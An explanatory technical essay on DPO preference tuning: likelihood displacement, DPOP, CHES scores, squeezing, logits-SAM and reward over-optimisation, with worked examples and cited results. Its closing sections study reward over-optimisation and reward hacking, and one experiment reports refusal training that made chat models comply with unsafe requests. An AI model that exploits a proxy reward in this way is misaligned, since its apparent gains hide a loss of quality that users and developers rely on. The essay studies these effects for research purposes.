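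The example also depends on the gap between the two probabilities of "apples", 0.9 and 0.6. If "apples" were equally likely after either number, the two pushes on it would cancel too. Such a gap is plausible when a wrong number makes the rest of a calculation harder to predict, but less plausible when the remaining words just repeat the question.

### Does a small edit distance predict displacement?

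Razin and colleagues tested edit distance as a predictor on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general chat preferences. They ranked its pairs by normalised edit distance and took five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from most to least similar. They trained models with DPO on each group separately, repeating the training three times, and recorded how the average log-probability of the chosen answers changed.

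Edit distance did not predict likelihood displacement. In almost every group the chosen answers became more likely, and the few declines were small. The results were similar on a second chat dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO in place of DPO. The CHES score, which is based on the model's internal representations, did identify the pairs that caused displacement.

This is good evidence against edit distance as a general rule, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about near-identical mathematical solutions. Two chat answers can share most of their wording and differ in an adjective or an extra closing sentence, with no error in either. The token-by-token account predicts a fall only under two conditions, neither of which edit distance measures: a long stretch of shared text follows the difference, and the model assigns that text a higher probability in the chosen answer.

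Yuan and colleagues' experiment with tweets shows the same weakness in nearly identical pairs. "Positive" and "Negative" are one edit apart, and so are "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", yet only the second pair made the chosen answer less likely. Normalising the distance would rank the two pairs correctly, since the second is longer. But a long shared introduction lowers the normalised distance as much as a long shared ending, and in the simple model only the ending reduces the probability of the chosen answer.

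A better test would sort pairs of mathematical solutions into groups by how much text the two solutions share after the first error, then train on each group separately. The chat experiment can't replace this test, and neither can Oh and colleagues' measurements, which compare whole datasets rather than pairs within one dataset.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without near-identical wording. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, such as "Yes" over "No", and the chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. These answers have no text in common, so shared endings can be only one of several causes of displacement.

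Pairs with a small edit distance may also be worth keeping. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality that favours a large difference in reward and a small distance between the answers, including a small edit distance, because such pairs differ mainly in what the model is supposed to learn. By that standard, the two sentences about apples are excellent training data, even though a DPO step on them can make the correct one less likely.

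### The DPOP loss

DPOP keeps such pairs and changes the loss. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reproduce the new loss. Written with the implicit reward $\hat r$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda\max(0,\, -\hat r(y_w))\big)\Big]$$

Without the last term, a penalty with weight $\lambda$, this is the DPO loss. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen answer is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. Below that level, the penalty grows in proportion to the drop in the answer's log-probability.

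In the earlier example where both answers lost probability, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards were −0.5 for the chosen answer and −1.9 for the rejected one. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The quantity inside the sigmoid becomes −0.5 + 1.9 − 2.5 = −1.1, and the move that DPO rewarded now raises the loss to about 1.39. The other outcomes compare as follows:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | DPOP loss |
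|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −21 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −25 | −40 | 0.220 | 1.387 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −15 | −30 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Both rise | −4 | −19 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Both fall, rejected much further | −25 | −65 | 0.020 | 0.220 |

The last row shows that DPOP discourages displacement but does not rule it out. With $\lambda$ at 5, the rejected answer must lose six units of log-probability to offset each unit the chosen answer loses. The rejected answer's log-probability has no lower limit, so it can always fall far enough to do this. *Rethinking DPO* points out that DPOP shares this weakness with DPO.

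In the formula above, the penalty includes $\beta$ through the implicit reward, and the version in *Rethinking DPO* is equivalent. Yuan and colleagues' summary of the loss does not multiply the penalty by $\beta$, so a weight of 5 would give a loss of about 23.6 in the same example. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the abbreviation "DPOP" for a different method, which penalises an answer generated by the reference model.

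### What the penalty does during training

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so the penalty is zero and the first step is an ordinary DPO step. If that step lowers the chosen answer's probability, the penalty becomes positive. The loss then weights raising the chosen answer's log-probability $1+\lambda$ times as heavily as lowering the rejected answer's, or 6 times as heavily when $\lambda$ is 5.

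In the earlier example of entanglement, the squared gradient norms are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5. An ordinary step changes the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities in proportion to −1 and −4. With the penalty on, the changes are 6 × 4 − 5 = 19 for the chosen answer and 6 × 5 − 9 = 21 for the rejected one, so both rise. The chosen answer soon returns to its reference level, where the penalty switches off and its slow decline resumes. If the gradients stayed the same, about 19 ordinary steps would undo the chosen answer's gain from one penalised step, and over those 20 steps the rejected answer's log-probability would fall by a net 55 units. The chosen answer would therefore stay near its starting probability while the rejected one kept falling.

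A toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO* gave similar results. A small network learned preferences over four prompts, each with four possible answers, two of which were missing from the training data. DPOP prevented the chosen answers from losing probability, but in one case their probability barely changed. It also failed to suppress some of the answers missing from the data.

The penalty did better when the same researchers trained a real language model, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both chosen and rejected answers became less likely. Under DPOP, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the model stayed closer to its reference as measured by KL divergence. Together with Yuan and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries, this makes a solid case that DPOP can keep chosen answers from becoming less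 likely.

### Does DPOP make models better at mathematics?

Evidence on accuracy is much less consistent. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, and Oh and colleagues both trained models on the models' own correct and incorrect solutions and compared DPOP with plain DPO. *Rethinking DPO* made the same comparison with UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems.

| Source | Model | Test | DPO | DPOP |
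|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking DPO* | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 27.5% | 29.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of 5 tests | 41.0% | 44.9% |
| Oh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of 7 tests | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Oh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of 7 tests | 47.9% | 44.9% |
| Oh and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average of 7 tests | 29.7% | 25.0% |

The evidence for DPOP's gains is weaker than it looks. The GSM8K difference comes from one training run per method and is about the size one would expect from chance on a test of that length. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, most of DPOP's 3.9-point advantage comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition where the DPOP model solved seven problems and the DPO model solved two. DPO was ahead by more than eight points on MinervaMath, another of the five tests.

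The Llama result counts most against DPOP. The model averaged 29.6% before this training, so DPO barely changed that average and DPOP lowered it. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, its accuracy dropped from 43.2% to 33.3% with DPOP. The scores don't show whether the penalty kept the chosen solutions likely in that run. If it did, keeping them likely was not enough to preserve accuracy.

Sun and colleagues argue that added constraints such as DPOP's can bias training and make a model generalise less well. That might explain the Llama result, but in their own experiment the DPOP model scored higher than the DPO model, which gives the argument little support.

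DPOP's penalty may hold back useful learning on general chat. Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length. The model won 3.7% of the comparisons before preference tuning, 4.5% with DPOP and 9.4% with DPO. In chat data, the chosen answer is often the better of two ordinary ones, so there is less reason to preserve its probability than that of a correct proof or calculation.

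## Which training pairs cause likelihood displacement, and where does the probability go?

DPOP's penalty acts only after a chosen answer has lost probability. Another approach is to leave out the pairs that cause the loss, which requires knowing what they have in common. Edit distance didn't identify them, so Razin and colleagues started with the simplest case they could build, a single prompt with two one-token answers.

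### One prompt and two one-word answers

Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement about ends justifying means. Razin and colleagues first trained three models with one round of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, with answers such as "Yes", "Sure" and "Never". They then ran DPO for 100 steps on one randomly picked prompt, with one word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. They did ten runs for each pair of words and reported only those in which the loss fell at every step.

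| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token | Tokens that had gained most by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of "no" |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" and other spellings of it |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" |
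| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" |

The largest fall, in the first row, was harmless because almost all of the lost probability went to lower-case "yes", with or without a leading space (these are separate tokens).

The second row is more worrying because the probability of "Yes", the opposite of the chosen answer, had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5. By step 25 that gain had disappeared, and "no" with a leading space had replaced "Yes".

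Each fall in the table is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs. In the last four rows, the chosen token's probability rose and then partly fell back, but on average it still ended higher than it started. The formal definition of likelihood displacement compares the start of training with the end, so on average those four rows don't meet it.

Even so, the first two rows show that displacement doesn't require a large dataset, limited model capacity or initial SFT. It occurred with only one training pair, even in a model with 8 billion parameters. Without the initial SFT, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B still fell from 0.94 to 0.10. Most of the falls were much smaller with IPO instead of DPO, although the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B still fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

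### Why moving away from "Never" can lead to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues' explanation depends on how a language model scores tokens. In the last layer, each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding. The rest of the network turns the text so far into another vector, the hidden embedding. A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding.

To keep the mathematics manageable, the analysis treats the hidden embeddings as parameters that training can adjust directly, and it assumes very small steps. Let $W_w$ and $W_l$ be the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, and $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ their current probabilities. For a single pair of one-token answers, the chosen token's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

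$$m \;-\; (1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\langle W_w, W_l\rangle \;-\; \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi_z\, \langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

The term $m$ is never negative and raises the chosen token's log-probability. The second term lowers it when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The third lowers it when other likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction $W_w - W_l$. The more another token's unembedding aligns with that direction, the more its own log-probability rises.

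A toy model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate measures how negative a word is, and the second measures how common it is as a one-word reply. The hidden embedding is about (0.17, 0.98), which gives the initial probabilities below.

| Token | Unembedding | Initial probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
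| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0.6 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | 0.1 | −6 | −7.2 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 0.3 | +4 | +2.8 |

All changes below are in multiples of a small step size. The step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} = (-1, 2)$. "Never" is more negative than "No", so this direction points away from negativity, and the move raises the score of "Yes" by 4 while leaving that of "No" unchanged. The step also adjusts the unembeddings of the two trained tokens, which adds 1 to the score of "No" and subtracts 1 from that of "Never". But the probability-weighted average score rises by 1.2, which is more than the score of "No" rises, so the probability of "No" falls.

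Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, none labelled in this way. But Razin and colleagues found that, for every model and word pair in the table of falls, the part of $W_w - W_l$ at right angles to $W_w$ was larger than the part along it, so unrelated or opposite words can gain probability.

### A similarity score for whole answers

When answers have many tokens, the hidden embedding at every position matters too. Razin and colleagues condensed this part of the theory into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

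$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle \;-\; \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared norm of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen answer's log-probability.

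The CHES formula has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition, under which the chosen answer's probability falls when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. CHES uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients, so it needs only a forward pass over the data.

The score gains this convenience by simplifying the exact theorem, in which each inner product between two hidden embeddings has its own coefficient, between −2 and 2, that depends on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. The score sets every coefficient to 1 and omits the token unembeddings. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, just over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so the score gives a sizeable minority of the inner products the wrong sign.

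In the UltraFeedback test where edit distance had failed, Razin and colleagues also grouped the pairs by CHES score. In every model, the groups' ranking by CHES score exactly matched their ranking by change in the chosen answers' log-probability. Chosen answers became more probable in the low-scoring groups and much less probable in the highest-scoring one. A simpler measure, the similarity of the two answers' final hidden embeddings, did no better than edit distance.

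However, the score partly reflects length. The rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs. This is because current models give different texts hidden embeddings that point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive. If every inner product were exactly 1, a pair with a 100-token chosen answer and a 150-token rejected one would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the answers would give −7,500, regardless of their content.

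The comparison didn't include groups sorted by length alone, so it's unclear how much of the score's success comes from length. A length-normalised version divides the first term by the product of the two answers' lengths and the second by the square of the chosen answer's length. In the example, this version gives zero whichever answer is the chosen one.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

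Razin and colleagues used the normalised score when they tried to make two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. The prompts, about 370 for training and 65 for testing, came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse.

Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. Because the models were already fairly safe, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

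One round of DPO on data meant only to teach refusal made two models refuse less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The chosen answers lost probability and both models learned to comply with the requests instead, which is an example of catastrophic displacement.

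The pattern resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". When both answers are refusals, lowering the probability of the worse one also makes refusal in general less likely, because both answers share it. Pairs with two answers of the same type did tend to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. But this explanation is incomplete, because training only on pairs of non-refusals also reduced the refusal rate. By the same reasoning, lowering the probability of one compliant answer should have made compliance less likely.

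Razin and colleagues compared three ways of preventing the damage:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rates.
- Adding an SFT term for the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less, even with the term's weight tuned for the best result on the training prompts.
- Replacing the pairs with refusals and non-refusals that people had labelled, written by a variety of models, made the chosen answers more probable and avoided the loss of refusals.

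The filter keeps only 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18, and refusal rates dropped again once the researchers kept more than 15%. Training on so few pairs also changes a model less, which could explain why refusal rates didn't fall but not why they rose.

The severity of the damage depends on how aggressively the model is trained. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2B-IT at a fifth of the original learning rate and half the batch size. DPO lowered the refusal rate only from 80.5% to 77.0% on the training prompts, and from 72.3% to 70.8% on the test prompts, a difference of a single prompt. Razin and colleagues had deliberately used the largest learning rate that kept the loss stable, so their result shows how bad displacement can get in this setting. A developer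 who trains less aggressively might hardly notice it.

### The squeezing effect

The CHES score predicts which pairs lower the probability of their chosen answers, but not which other answers become more likely. For long answers, Razin and colleagues' theory gives no simple description of which ones gain probability. In 2024, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland at the University of British Columbia proposed that the probability moves to whatever was already most likely under the model. Ren's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, develops the idea.

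Take the negative gradient alone, acting on one token. It lowers the rejected token's score by one minus that token's probability, times the step size. It also raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose there are four tokens, D is the rejected one, and the step size is 1:

| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
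| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D's probability was already close to zero, so it falls by only 0.008. Yet A's probability rises by 0.09, nearly all of it from B and C, which the update did not target. This shift is called the squeezing effect. It happens because B's and C's scores rose slightly but A's rose far more, so B and C have lower probabilities after softmax.

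This effect depends on the distribution being lopsided. If all four tokens start at 0.25, the same step lowers D to 0.11 and raises each of the others to about 0.30. The problem also grows as D becomes less likely, because the push on D's score is at 99% of its maximum when D's probability is 0.01 and stays near that maximum however small the probability becomes.

DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down less strongly as the margin between them grows, but this weakening is slow. Suppose the rejected answer has lost 20 units of log-probability, making it nearly 500 million times less probable, while the chosen answer has lost none. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is only 2, and both pushes still have 24% of their initial weight. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy" rejected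 answers for which DPO does not reduce the gradient enough.

Razin and colleagues raised a serious objection to this account. DPO never applies the negative gradient alone. If B in the example is the chosen token and both pushes act on the same distribution, the changes to A and C cancel exactly. B's score rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and B's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.33. Razin and colleagues proved that in this setting, with one prompt, single-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, the chosen token can never lose probability. Their own theory avoids this result only because it lets the hidden embedding change.

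Ren accepts the calculation but replies that the cancellation rarely lasts beyond the first token. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", both pushes act on the same distribution only at "I". After the answers diverge, the pushes act in different contexts, so nothing cancels the squeezing from the rejected answer.

Over many examples, raising the probability of chosen answers spreads probability over many continuations, because those answers differ from one another. Lowering the probability of rejected answers keeps moving it to the same few likely tokens. Ren tested this on random sequences in a tiny model with a 16-token vocabulary and fixed hidden embeddings. Training on chosen sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter, while adding rejected sequences of the same length made them more concentrated.

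The main evidence from real language models comes from two chat datasets and models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren tracked the log-probability of many kinds of answer during DPO, including the chosen ones, rephrasings and random strings of words. Nearly all of them fell, but one artificial sequence rose throughout. Ren built it by taking the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding text of the chosen answer. The squeezing effect should move probability to these tokens. But the model wouldn't write this sequence as an answer, and it may not be grammatical, so its rise is weak evidence about whether the model's actual answers got better or worse.

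To test whether improbable rejected answers cause the problem, Ren also made them more probable before DPO by adding them to the SFT data. Most answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the probability of the artificial sequence dropped sharply when DPO began. Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four rounds of DPO on both models, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. This is decent support for the mechanism, at least in chat. The method looks riskier for mathematics because it first trains the model to write wrong solutions.

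### An account based on curvature

Luo and colleagues describe the squeezing effect in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as one moves in a given direction. They start from the model's prediction error, the difference between its probabilities for all tokens and a target that gives one token a probability of 1. They split this error into components along different directions in the space of token scores. In one training step, the component $e_k$ becomes approximately

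$$e_k^{\text{new}} \approx \big(1 - \eta\mu\,[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2]\big)\, e_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the curvature in that direction, $\mu$ is the squared length of the hidden embedding and $\eta$ is the step size. For ordinary gradient descent, $\tilde\rho$ is zero.

For a chosen answer, $\eta$ is positive and the error shrinks. Luo and colleagues represent the push against a rejected answer by a negative $\eta$, which makes the error grow, fastest where the curvature is high. If $\mu$ is 1 and $\eta$ is −0.1, a component of the error with a curvature of 0.5 grows by 5% in one step, while one with a curvature of 0.01 grows by only 0.1%. Under softmax, the directions with high curvature are those that change the scores of tokens with substantial probability. The errors that grow fastest therefore involve tokens that were already likely, much as in the squeezing example.

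The formula also suggests a remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). This existing training method computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters, where the loss is higher, to steer training away from sharply curved regions. SAM makes $\tilde\rho$ non-zero, which slows the growth if $\tilde\rho$ has the same sign as $\eta$. In the example, setting $\tilde\rho$ to −0.5 reduces the growth from 5% to 3.75% per step. Full SAM nearly doubles the computation, so Luo and colleagues use a version called logits-SAM, which shifts only the output layer's parameters and adds 2–3% to the training time.

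In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM made the chosen answers more probable, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident answers from gaining. Logits-SAM also improved the models' output, as judged by GPT models:

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue, wins against chosen answers | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries, wins against chosen answers | 34.8% | 36.6% |
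| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |

In the refusal experiment at the lower learning rate, DPO with logits-SAM left the refusal rate on the training prompts at 81.4%, just above its starting point. Filtering out half the pairs by CHES score alone raised it to 84.6%, and combining the two raised it to 93.2%. But the gains depend on the size of the shift that logits-SAM applies. With a shift a hundred times larger than the best one, Pythia did worse at both dialogue and summarising than it did with plain DPO.

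The evidence that SAM helps is stronger than the evidence for the theory behind it. The equations assume fixed hidden embeddings and treat the two pushes separately, so they describe only how the negative gradient behaves on its own and leave the objection about cancellation unresolved. The higher win rates also don't prove that squeezing was holding DPO back. SAM often improves models in ordinary supervised learning, where there are no rejected answers to cause squeezing, so it may have helped here for reasons unrelated to squeezing.

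### Does a bigger model or a smaller dataset help?

Before Razin and colleagues' work, researchers commonly suspected that displacement happened because models couldn't satisfy many preferences at once. According to their summary, a 2024 paper by Tajwar and colleagues attributed it to limited model capacity, the number of training examples and similarity between the preferred and rejected answers.

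Similarity between the chosen and rejected answers has held up best as an explanation, when it is measured in the model's internal representations instead of in the text. The single-prompt experiment shows that displacement requires neither limited capacity nor a large dataset. Either could still make it worse, and having more examples probably does. Razin and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model with one-token answers, adding a pair for a second prompt can lower the probability of the chosen answer to the first. This happens most obviously when the pairs contradict each other, with the chosen answer to one prompt being the rejected answer to the other. It can also happen without a contradiction, if the model finds the added pair's chosen answer more probable than the added pair's rejected answer when given the first prompt. Training then tends to move probability towards the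 added pair's chosen answer on both prompts.

Training against a single rejected answer has little effect on an unrelated prompt, but a dataset contains thousands of rejected answers. Ren argues that their combined squeezing eventually outweighs the direct push towards each chosen answer. On this view, the hidden embeddings explain why some pairs are harmful straight away, and squeezing explains why almost all responses become less likely late in a long run.

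The two theories also differ on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues expect it to go to tokens whose unembeddings align with $W_w - W_l$, and Ren expects it to go to tokens that were already likely. Both can be true, because Razin and colleagues' result is about log-probabilities, and the same rise in log-probability adds far more probability to a likely token. A log-probability rise of 0.1 takes a token with probability 0.30 to about 0.33, but takes one with probability 0.0003 to only about 0.00033.

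### Where does the probability go in a mathematical solution?

Razin and colleagues argue that displacement is especially dangerous in mathematics, because so few answers are correct that almost any displacement is catastrophic. They regard earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on mathematical benchmarks as examples of this.

The argument treats a solution as if it were only its final answer, but probability that leaves one correct solution can go to another. Similarly, a developer who watched only the probability of "Yes" fall from 0.99 to 0.03 would have missed that the model was still answering affirmatively.

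The experiments behind these theories used one-word opinions, chat, summaries and refusals, so for mathematics one has to reason from the mechanism. If squeezing dominates, the result should depend on what the model already believed. Consider the point in a solution where the model writes the result of a calculation, and suppose the negative gradient acts there without a matching push for the right number. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

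| | Correct number | Most likely wrong number | Rejected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy step, before | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Easy step, after | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Hard step, before | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Hard step, after | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The rejected number becomes less likely on both steps, as intended. Squeezing makes the model more reliable on the easy step, but on the hard step it strengthens a mistake that isn't in the training pair.

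Much of the change in a solution's probability may come from its words rather than its numbers. In the earlier example of the apples, the correct number gained probability while the words after it lost some. This loss would not affect the calculation if the probability went to a different wording, such as "apples are in the basket", but it could change the answer if the probability went to a further, mistaken step of arithmetic. The log-probability of the recorded solution can fall by the same amount in both cases, so distinguishing them requires having the model write new solutions and checking whether they are right.

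## Is falling likelihood a form of reward over-optimisation?

Reward over-optimisation resembles likelihood displacement in that the training objective improves while something else deteriorates. Displacement lowers the probability of particular answers in a dataset, whereas over-optimisation lowers the quality of what the model writes. Either can occur without the other, although in DPO they often appear together, partly for the same reason.

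### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first extensive measurements of reward over-optimisation in language models. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold reward model, then used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold scores of its answers.

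They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one, and set the initial model's gold score to zero. The gold scores then follow two simple curves:

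$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

With made-up values of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
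|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

The peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Whatever the constants, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, and after that the model is worse than when it started.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score still rises. For it to fall, the relationship between the two scores has to change on unusual answers. Longer answers, for example, may be better throughout the proxy's training data, but not at five times the lengths found there. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to failures of this kind,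 which affected larger proxies less.

The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised.

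### What can the term mean without a reward model?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the model that writes the answers, the proxy that scores them and the standard of true quality are separate. In DPO, the same network writes and scores the answers. An answer's implicit reward rises only if the model becomes more likely to write it, so there is no fixed scorer to exploit.

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that reward hacking is not well defined for methods like DPO. They looked instead for its usual symptom, a decline in quality as the model moves further from its reference model.

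They fine-tuned three openly available Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. Then they trained each model on 92,000 preference pairs, separately with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. A small β allows a wide KL budget, so the model can end up far from the reference model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

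For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With wide KL budgets, most of the 6.9B runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The model had seen each pair at most once, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense of memorising repeated examples.

Model size made a large difference. The 1B models drifted furthest and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately, while the 6.9B models performed better and were more robust. IPO, which sets a fixed target for the margin, also held up better than DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly declined. The decline remained after a correction for length, which suggests that the models were not simply exploiting a preference for long summaries.

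A win rate based on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence comes from the repeated shape rather than any single result. GPT-4's judgements may also differ from those of the people who labelled the pairs, so a model could score worse with GPT-4 while improving by the labellers' standard.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using one gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries with β at 0.01, existing methods typically peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, so a mismatch between labels and judge can't fully explain the decline.

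Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted Rafailov and colleagues' win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, and that is the type of curve that describes best-of-n sampling. The win rates therefore resemble classic over-optimisation in the general shape of their curve, which doesn't identify a particular mechanism.

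The statistics that developers normally watch during training were poor predictors of the win rate. Implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models scored higher on both measures. The training loss was no better a predictor.

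*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) found a more striking mismatch in LLaMA-2-7B. Across 13 values of β, models with a larger final DPO margin tended to score lower on logic questions (correlation −0.91). However, the score came from only three questions, and the same correlation in Mistral 7B was +0.27, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

### A loss with too many solutions

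Kim and colleagues' theorem implies that the DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of answers outside the dataset. This is because 92,000 pairs supply only 92,000 constraints on a function that has a value for every possible answer to every possible prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues make this precise by writing the dataset as a matrix. Each row is a pair and each column is a possible answer to a particular prompt, with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrix by the vector of log ratios gives the margins, up to the factor β. Any change to the log ratios that the matrix maps to zero therefore changes neither the margins nor the loss. Because the matrix has far more columns than rows, infinitely many such changes exist, and some of them move probability to answers that the dataset doesn't contain.

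Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset contains two contradictory pairs, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the first pair has margin $m$, the second has margin $-m$, and the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m})\big]$$

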